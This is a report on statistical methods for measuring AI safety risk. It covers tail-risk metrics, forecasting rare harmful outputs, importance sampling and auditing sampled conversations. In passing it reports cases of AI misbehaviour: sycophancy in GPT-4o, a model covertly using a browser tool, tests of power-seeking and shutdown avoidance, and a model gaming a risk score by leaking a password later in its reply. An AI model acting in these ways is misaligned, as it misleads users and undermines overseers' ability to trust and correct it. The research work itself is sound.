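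The card also includes results that address some of the problems above. For attacks that adapt over several messages, OpenAI reports how often the model resists every attempt as the number of attempts grows. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI separately counted flags for more severe misbehaviour, and Astra received about half as many as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This count is closer to a measure of expected harm than a pass rate on hard prompts, although "more severe" still groups very different failures together.

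Percentages near 100 can hide large improvements as well as large risks. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in outside content such as web pages, up from 96.23%. The gain is less than four percentage points, but the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports how often the model gives harmless answers and how often it refuses harmless requests. Reporting both makes it harder for a model to get a good result by refusing everything.

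For catastrophic risks, both companies use separate thresholds or verdicts instead of an average. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities separately, so a good result in one area can't cancel out a bad one in another. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is rated High for self-improvement. These ratings describe what a model could do and don't estimate how much harm it will cause.

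Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers both the likelihood and the size of four catastrophic risks. In February it rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty", and the other three as very low or "very low but not negligible". These ratings avoid false precision, but readers can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. Anthropic also chooses the risks, runs the tests and judges the results, so it could pass by setting a lenient threshold or leaving out a hazard.

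### When an average is good enough

Averages are easy to calculate and stable. A failure rate of 2% on 12,000 random prompts has a 95% margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point, and people can calculate it without agreeing on how bad each failure is. Two companies that use the same prompts and judge can compare their models directly. The *SHARP* results also support using the average, which ranked the 11 models almost exactly as CVaR did.

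An average safety score is most informative when the severity of a failure has a limit. If no failure can do more than M units of harm, expected harm can't exceed the failure rate multiplied by M. A lower rate of invented court citations almost certainly means less harm, because even the largest penalties for them have been modest. But M is so large for help with biological weapons that expected harm could be high even if the failure rate is low.

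Averages are also a good way to catch an update that makes a model slightly worse in millions of conversations. A CVaR for the worst 1% of answers could miss this change if those answers stayed the same. But the test has to cover the fault, and OpenAI's tests didn't cover GPT-4o's sycophancy.

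## Can rare harmful outputs be forecast before release?

A failure that occurs once in a million queries will rarely show up in a test, but a model that answers a billion queries a day would fail that way about 1,000 times a day. To estimate such rates before release, researchers measure how close a model comes to failing on each prompt, not just whether it fails.

A model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it is harmful. If that chance is one in 10,000, almost any test will class the prompt as safe, but if a million people send it, about 100 will get a harmful answer.

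### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first recorded each model's greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
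|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few samples, but to more after about 1,000. Which ranking matters depends on the risk being measured. Sampling one random answer per request estimates how many harmful answers to expect in total, while sampling 10,000 per request shows how many different requests a persistent user, or a large group of users, could eventually get answered.

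With so many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the results. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never failed would appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests. The 17.9% in the table for Olmo-3-7B implies that this study's judge did better on that model's answers, with at most about one false alarm in 50,000 if its mistakes were random. At that error rate, the true figure for Llama-3.1-8B would still be about 68%.

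### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
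3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S, the share of all prompts that would score at least as high. For the i-th highest of M test prompts, the usual estimate is i/(M + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in n reaches is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and the matching probability is p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, with scores whose chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially, which is the borderline between a thin and a heavy tail. They justify this partly by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink as developers train it with more computing power, so the main support for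 the line is how well it fits.

In an invented example, a company tests 999 prompts. The ten highest elicitation probabilities lie exactly on a line, from one in a million for the tenth highest to one in 1,000 for the highest.

| | Share of prompts at least this risky (S) | Score (ψ) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth highest in the test | 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| Highest in the test | 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
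| Forecast for 10,000 prompts | 1 in 10,000 | −1.24 | 3.2% |
| Forecast for 100,000 prompts | 1 in 100,000 | −0.55 | 18% |

Between the two test rows, ln S falls by 2.303 while the score rises by 0.693, so a is −3.32, and b is −13.33. For 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.51, so the forecast score is (11.51 − 13.33)/3.32, or −0.55, which converts to a probability of 18%.

If the company had sampled one answer to each test prompt, it would have had about a 0.1% chance of seeing any harmful output. If the line holds, 100,000 new prompts would produce about 1.5 harmful outputs on average, with a 77% chance of at least one. The average of the 999 measured probabilities would be about 11 times too low, because most of the risk comes from prompts too rare to appear reliably in the test.

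### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries about each. They then calculated the probability that each of four other Claude models would reply with one particular harmful sentence, a calculation that requires no sampling. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries.

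The lognormal baseline, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the test scores, while the method fits a line to the top ten. Errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| | Line through the top ten | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, highest probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of the highest probability that were too low | 34% | 72% |
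| Mean error, share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean error, chance of any harmful output (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The mean error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. For the mean to be that high, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. A company that relied on a single forecast would usually get a useful answer, but it would occasionally be off by a factor of more than 1,000.

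The mean error for the highest probability fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for useful instructions. The mean error was only 0.17, probably in part because so few samples can't measure very small probabilities.

Researchers also tested the forecasts on queries from users with no bad intentions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under about 100,000 different sets of instructions. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Models may behave differently when they act freely than when they choose between two options.

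These deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. A company using 1,000 test prompts to forecast a billion daily queries would have to extend the line to a deployment a million times larger than the test, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### When the line bends

Anthropic's research summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also suggests how the method can fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly.

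In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

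One possible reason is that the scores have a heavier tail than the line assumes. Another is that the test can miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a new trick that works half the time. A test of 999 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case its top ten scores carry no information about the trick. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about ten of them, which would produce about five harmful outputs on top of the 1.5 in the earlier forecast.

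This may explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues tended to be too high, while those on WildChat were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of placing the top scores makes the line slightly too steep on average, which pushes forecasts up. In the Claude experiments, one set of instructions generated all the queries about a given substance, so a test was unlikely to miss a whole category. Real users' queries are more varied, so a test is more likely to miss one.

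Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned models to make the scores follow the line more closely, with safeguards against making the models riskier. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts and about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. They warn that training against any risk score can teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked sampled replies for this and found no leaks.

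### Importance sampling

To use the line, an analyst needs each prompt's elicitation probability, and sampling thousands of answers per prompt takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by measuring the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample answers from a second model that is more prone to fail, called the proposal model, and correct for the difference. If x₁ to x_k are the k sampled answers, the estimate is

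elicitation probability ≈ (1/k) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 if the judge marks an answer as harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the real model would give that exact answer, and q is the probability that the proposal model would give it.

Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the proposal model gives it once in ten. Among 1,000 samples from the proposal model, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001, so they add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate, one in 100,000. With 1,000 samples from the real model, the chance of seeing no harmful answer would be 99%.

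In tests on harmful requests, flattery and invented facts, the estimates matched those from direct sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

This efficiency let the researchers study how much wording matters. They had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several powers of ten. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, Phi-4's probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

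The worst of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, so the team checked the result by direct sampling. On 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases. Wording therefore has a real effect, and testing one wording of each request is a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people make the same request in their own words.

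The researchers also used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%. If a share F of test prompts has an elicitation probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the split was random, so paraphrases of nearly every request probably appeared in both sets.

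### Cutting the number of samples further

An importance-sampling estimate can be far off if the proposal model fails in different ways from the real one. Suppose the real model in the example also gives a second harmful answer with a probability of four in 100,000, and the proposal model gives it with a probability of only one in 10,000. About 90% of the time, 1,000 samples from the proposal model will not include this answer, and the estimate will be one in 100,000 when the true probability is five in 100,000. If the answer appears once, it counts as 0.4 of a harmful answer and raises the estimate to 41 in 100,000, about eight times too high.

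In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri introduced a method that avoids these weights. They measure how often harmful answers occur in a series of blends between a model and a less safe version of it, then extend the trend to the model itself. If a blend four steps from the model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each step towards the model cuts the rate tenfold, the estimate for the model is one in 100,000. On harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to distinguish prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers from prompts that almost never do. It also beat importance sampling, though sorting prompts into two groups is easier than estimating each prompt's rate.

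Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one such batch of about 1,000 labelled answers. They use the probabilities of the words in each failing answer to calculate how quickly that answer becomes rarer closer to the real model, then average these rates to get the slope of the trend. They tested this on insecure computer code, where a program can check for failures, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. Some failures were as rare as a few in 100,000.

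Reichherzer and colleagues compared their method with importance sampling, and neither was consistently more accurate. On short pieces of code that could fail in only one way, the best version of importance sampling was more accurate, although it needed about four times as many labelled answers. On longer code with several possible failures, importance sampling was sometimes wrong by orders of magnitude. In one case its estimate was about 1% of the true rate, while their method overestimated the rate by about 30%. Nobody could have known in advance which method to trust, because that depends on whether the batch contains the real model's typical failures.

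*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of even rarer events, down to one in a billion, by training the proposal model to produce the event while keeping the weights stable. In the case that was easiest to check, whether certain words appear in a text, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. But the events weren't harmful outputs, and the two models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) proposes a broader framework that doesn't rely on a proposal model. When Yang and colleagues tried its sampling method on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

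The best method also depends on which errors matter most. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that an estimate that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high may only waste an auditor's time. One existing measure of error is

ln(estimate/truth) + truth/estimate − 1.

This measure gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. An estimate of zero, which some methods often give for the rarest events, would get an infinite penalty, so Parulekar and Liu adjust the formula to keep it finite. In their experiments on very small models, one method did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate often did better when underestimates counted more.

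### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has taken a more direct approach to choosing test prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They use the rate of bad replies as a forecast for the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method as an addition to targeted tests.

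The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports that the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations and four models from the GPT-5 series. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at any data from real use, which makes the result more convincing. AlgeriaTech reports that the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, and by around a factor of ten at worst. Replaying the conversations also unexpectedly revealed that GPT-5.1 was secretly using a browser tool as a calculator.

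These forecasts are much more accurate than those from the fitted line, but they cover behaviour that is much more common. According to AlgeriaTech, the method can't reliably detect anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would occur almost 5,000 times daily. Replayed conversations could supply realistic prompts for importance sampling, which would measure the small probabilities.

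### Changing users, larger models and fallible judges

All these forecasts depend on future users behaving like the people or programs that supplied the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. Replayed conversations have the same weakness, because they come from people using an older model.

People also copy prompts that work, but the line treats each new prompt as an independent draw. Many flagged messages in public chat logs are copies. In the invented example, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts has an 18% chance of producing a harmful answer. If someone posts it on a forum and people send it 10,000 times, it will produce about 1,800 harmful answers, compared with a forecast of 1.5 for all 100,000 prompts.

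Most of the evidence on importance sampling comes from small open models, since the method needs each answer's exact probability under both models. Companies can calculate these probabilities for their own models, but outsiders usually can't. Today's leading models also write long chains of reasoning and carry out tasks over many steps. An answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its words, so small differences between the two models compound over long outputs. If their probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction on each of 1,000 words, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but they haven't tested these extensions.

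Judges also introduce error. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers only halves the estimate, which matters little when estimates span many powers of ten. False alarms are worse, because direct sampling can't measure failures that are much rarer than the false alarms.

In importance sampling, one wrongly flagged answer can make the estimate far too high. Each harmful answer in the first example has a weight of 0.0001, but an ordinary refusal would have a weight of about 1 because the real model often gives one. If the judge wrongly flagged a single refusal among the 1,000 samples, the estimate would rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. A person should read the few flagged answers with the largest weights before anyone relies on the result.

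### The tail of a probability and the tail of harm

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, as insurers do for floods, but they forecast a probability, which can't exceed 1. If the line in the invented example held for a billion prompts, the riskiest prompt would have an elicitation probability of about 90%, so going to a trillion prompts could raise the highest probability only slightly. Financial losses and deaths have no such limit near the values already seen.

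These methods count every failure equally, as an average safety score does, so they forecast how often failures will occur but not how bad they will be. Calculating a CVaR from elicitation probabilities wouldn't help, because it would average the probabilities for the riskiest prompts without including the damage the outputs could cause.

If losses are heavy tailed, even a perfect forecast of the number of failures leaves most of the uncertainty about the harm. Suppose a company correctly forecasts that a new model will help with exactly 100 frauds. If each fraud costs the victim $10, the total loss is $1,000. If losses instead follow a power law with a minimum of $10 and a tail exponent of 1.1, the largest of the 100 will typically be several hundred dollars, but it has a 1% chance of exceeding $43,000.

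Jones and colleagues made separate forecasts for each substance, but failures involving the same substance can still differ greatly in harm. Some of their target sentences only name the ingredients of a well-known poison, which an encyclopedia also lists, so one such failure may provide almost no uplift. Detailed help from a stronger model could be far more dangerous, but a yes-or-no judge could count each as one failure.

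Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, replace the yes-or-no judge with a graded score. Their method finds the score that, say, the worst 10% of replies exceed, generates similar prompts whose replies also exceed it, and repeats the process from those prompts. After three rounds, it reaches replies that only about one prompt in 1,000 would produce. The method needs no access to a model's inner workings, and they tried it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries per estimate.

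Eshra and colleagues scored replies by length and repetition, both of which can waste computing power. They caution that their probabilities apply to artificial prompts and don't estimate how often such replies occur in real use. The same procedure could in principle estimate the severity tail of harmful answers, but it would need a score that tracks damage, which can seldom be judged from the text of a reply.

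## How much can an audit of randomly sampled conversations detect?

Once a model is in use, a company or an outside auditor can draw a random sample of real conversations and count how many caused harm. The auditor doesn't have to guess what users will ask, as forecasters must before release. But if severe harm is rare enough, the sample will almost certainly contain none of it, so finding none doesn't rule it out.

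### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of all conversations are severe. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that could still plausibly produce a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If a random sample of n conversations contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

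| Conversations sampled | Upper limit if none is severe | Chance of finding a severe one if the true rate is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 10% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |

If one conversation in 10 million involved severe harm, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such conversations every day. An auditor who read 10,000 randomly sampled conversations would almost certainly find none, and couldn't rule out there being 30,000 a day.

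Readers can easily mistake the upper limit for an estimate. Drug safety specialists use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

### What a clean audit says about expected harm

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often harm occurs. To bound the expected harm, the auditor has to multiply that rate by the average severity of a harmful conversation, which can't be estimated from a sample that contains none. In the table below, an auditor has found no harm in 10,000 conversations, so the upper bound is 300 harmful conversations per million.

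| Severity of a harmful conversation | Average severity | Upper limit on expected harm per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, average $100 | $100 | $30,000 |
| Power law, minimum $100, α = 1.5 | $300 | $90,000 |
| Power law, minimum $100, α = 1.1 | $1,100 | $330,000 |
| Power law, minimum $100, α = 1 or less | Infinite unless something caps it | None |

If severity has a thin tail, the auditor can estimate its average well from other sources, such as 100 representative complaints. If it follows a power law, even 100 large cases may only narrow the tail exponent α to between 0.9 and 1.3, so the auditor may not know whether the average is finite.

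The limit is too high to be useful for catastrophic harm. In the earlier example, each dangerous conversation had a one in a million chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. If a service has 100 million conversations a day and an audit finds no dangerous ones in a random sample of 10,000, there could still be 11 million of them a year, which would cause an expected 1.1 million deaths.

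Most real audits find some minor harm. If an auditor finds 100 harmful conversations and uses them to estimate the total harm across all conversations, the estimate will be roughly right if harm follows an exponential distribution. Under a power law with α = 1.1, it will usually be far too low, because the worst 1% of harmful conversations account for most of the harm and the sample contains only about one of them.

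### False alarms at low prevalence

Reading 30 million conversations at two minutes each would take people a million hours. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise and group conversations with a language model for $48.81 per 100,000. At that price, 30 million would cost about $15,000, so the main obstacle would be the model's mistakes.

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a rate of 0.01%. A classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. About 92% of its flags are wrong, and counting them all as harmful gives a rate of 0.109%, nearly 11 times the true rate.

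Missed cases distort the measured rate much less. For example, Sharma and colleagues report that the first screening step in the Claude.ai survey kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs, so the survey's rates may be slightly more than a tenth too low.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) measure how often users of Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that about half of all flags are wrong when the true rate of violations and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%. They therefore concentrate on reducing false alarms.

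If one in 10 million conversations were severe, a sample of 30 million would contain about three, and the classifier would produce 30,000 false alarms. People could check 30,000 flags in about 1,000 hours, but they wouldn't see the severe conversations the classifier missed. If the classifier catches only half of severe conversations and the checkers find none among the flags, the upper limit on the rate of severe conversations is one in 5 million, compared with one in 10 million for a classifier that catches them all.

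### Correcting the measured rate

If people can't check every flag, they can estimate the classifier's error rates from a smaller set of conversations that they have labelled themselves. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f),

where f is the false-positive rate and r is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches. In the example above, the measured rate is 0.109%, f is 0.1% and r is 90%, so the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899, or 0.01%, which is correct.

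The correction fails if the estimate of f is even slightly wrong. If f is 0.1% but the estimate from the labelled set is 0.09%, the corrected rate is 0.021%, twice the true value. If the estimate is 0.11%, the corrected rate is below zero. People would have to label about 100,000 harmless conversations to estimate f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, and even that wouldn't be precise enough here.

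The correction sometimes gives impossible results in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to models that recommend films, and three of four corrected rates fell below zero because one error rate was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows a common convention and replaces negative results with zero, but in a safety audit a reader could take the zero to mean that there was no harm.

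The correction also magnifies errors when the classifier is weak, because it divides by r − f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction is especially risky when an analyst reuses error rates measured on a different model. When Fiedler had a language model mark answers to biology questions, r − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Sharing one set of error rates between two models could reverse their ranking, with a margin of error that made the wrong ranking look certain. A company that releases a new model should therefore measure its classifier's error rates again on that model's output.

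If a classifier misses every failure, no formula can recover the failure rate from its results. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, which by the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 3%. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The check was designed to catch crashes and a few fixed errors, and it ignored comments from a language model that also reviewed the conversations. In a larger set of 220 conversations, that model noted a suspected bug in 125, all of which the check passed.

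### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

An auditor can find more harmful conversations with the same number of reviews by concentrating on those that look risky, then correcting for the uneven sampling:

1. Give every conversation a risk score with a cheap classifier.
2. Divide the conversations into groups, called strata, by score.
3. Draw a random sample from each stratum, taking a larger share of the high-risk ones. Every conversation must have some chance of selection.
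4. Have people, or a more accurate model, label the sampled conversations.
5. Weight each harmful conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. If one in 200 conversations in a stratum was sampled, each counts as 200.
6. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of conversations.

The weights make the estimate right on average. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for reports under the European Union's law on online platforms. It explains that poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a person decides whether each sampled item breaks the rules.

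Suppose a service has a million conversations, and the classifier puts 10,000 in a high-risk stratum, 80 of them harmful, and 990,000 in a low-risk stratum, 20 of them harmful. An auditor reviews 5,000 high-risk conversations, counting each as two, and 4,950 low-risk ones, counting each as 200. On average, the auditor finds 40 harmful conversations in the high-risk sample and 0.1 in the low-risk sample, so the average estimate is 40 × 2 + 0.1 × 200, or 100, the true number. The standard error is about 64, compared with 100 for a simple random sample of the same size.

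That is a clear improvement, but most of the remaining error comes from the low-risk stratum. Suppose 99 of the harmful conversations cost $100 each, and one in the low-risk stratum, perhaps a polite request to edit an invoice, costs $1 million.

| Harmful conversations in the low-risk sample | Chance | Estimated number of harmful conversations | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | About 80 | About $8,000 |
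| One that cost $100 | 9% | About 280 | About $28,000 |
| The one that cost $1 million | 0.5% | About 280 | About $200 million |
| *True values* | | *100* | *$1.01 million* |

The estimated loss is still right on average, but no single audit would come close. In 99.5% of audits the estimate is far too low, and in the other 0.5% it is about 200 times too high. If an auditor finds the high-loss case, deleting it as an outlier would guarantee an underestimate. It is better to describe the case separately and give the estimate both with and without it.

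### How Pinterest measures prevalence

Social media companies have worked on this problem for years. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) combines classifier scores for all content with a small set of human labels to estimate prevalence and an upper limit on it. Dobi and colleagues have run their system for measuring prevalence at Pinterest daily for more than a year. They define prevalence as the share of views that went to content breaking a given rule, so each post counts in proportion to its views.

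A post's chance of entering the daily sample depends on its views and its risk score, and a small added constant keeps that chance above zero. A language model labels the sampled posts, and people check some of its labels. Typical samples contain 10,000 to 100,000 posts per rule. Rule-breaking posts were 6 to 11 times as common in samples that used risk scores as in samples based on views alone.

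Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using them made the margin of error 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. But when Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample on the riskiest posts, the margin became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because the few other posts in the sample had enormous weights. The Pinterest system checks for days when a handful of such posts dominate the estimate, and experts review the most influential ones before anyone accepts a sudden rise as real.

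Chatbot companies could copy most of this design, but a conversation usually has one reader, so they would have to replace view counts with something like the number of people who could be harmed.

### Sampling accounts and model versions

Some harm can't be seen in any single conversation, such as a delusion strengthened by months of flattery. To find it, an auditor has to sample accounts and read each one's conversations over several weeks or months. If one account in 10,000 shows such harm, the auditor needs to sample about 30,000 accounts for a 95% chance of finding a case. At 100 conversations per account, that is 3 million conversations.

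An auditor who picks accounts by drawing random conversations oversamples heavy users, because an account with 300 conversations is 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with three. Weighting each account by the inverse of its number of conversations corrects for this.

An audit also reveals less when its conversations come from only a few accounts. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 conversations from 100 accounts and finds no harm. If each account's conversations are either all harmful or all harmless, the auditor has made only 100 independent observations, so the upper limit on the rate of harm is 3% instead of 0.03%.

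Automated reviewers are likely to struggle with long conversation histories. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs was better at noticing an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language than at noticing an error that depended on earlier messages, such as an item in the basket that the customer had never ordered.

The timing of a sample matters because a faulty update can affect every user for a few days. OpenAI's unusually flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about four days in April 2025. An auditor who sampled one random day that year would have had about a 1% chance of picking one of those days. A sample of 10,000 conversations spread evenly over the year would have included about 110 from the faulty version, enough to measure only a common problem. If the auditor instead sampled 10,000 conversations after each release, a harm that affected 1% of them would appear about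 100 times.

### Clio as an audit tool

Clio lets Anthropic's staff study conversations without reading them. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Another model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information, and staff browse the rest. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

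To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in such tools, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. If one conversation in 10 million were severe, a sample would need about 500 million conversations to include 50 severe ones, and Clio would group those together only if they resembled each other. Anthropic drops the minimum when it uses Clio to investigate misuse, and a few authorised employees can then trace results back to accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is "not useful" for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

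Clio is better at finding many small, related cases. It revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic banned them. A reviewer who read a random sample one conversation at a time would probably have passed every one.

### What outsiders can sample

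No published outside audit seems to have measured harm in a random sample of a chatbot's private conversations. The closest thing is a sample that courts ordered OpenAI to produce in a copyright suit brought by news organisations, which want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. The news organisations asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a federal court upheld the order for the 20 million in January 2026. In March, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

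If one conversation in 10 million were severe, a random sample of 20 million would have an 86% chance of including at least one. But this sample covers only December 2022 to November 2024, and the law firm Anderson Kill notes that it leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and those of Enterprise customers. Someone planning a crime is probably more likely than most users to delete a conversation, so the worst cases may be missing.

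The dispute also shows why an auditor should control the sampling. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports the news organisations' allegations that heavy redactions made the logs unusable and that OpenAI replaced millions of them. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users, according to *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (24matins, 2026).

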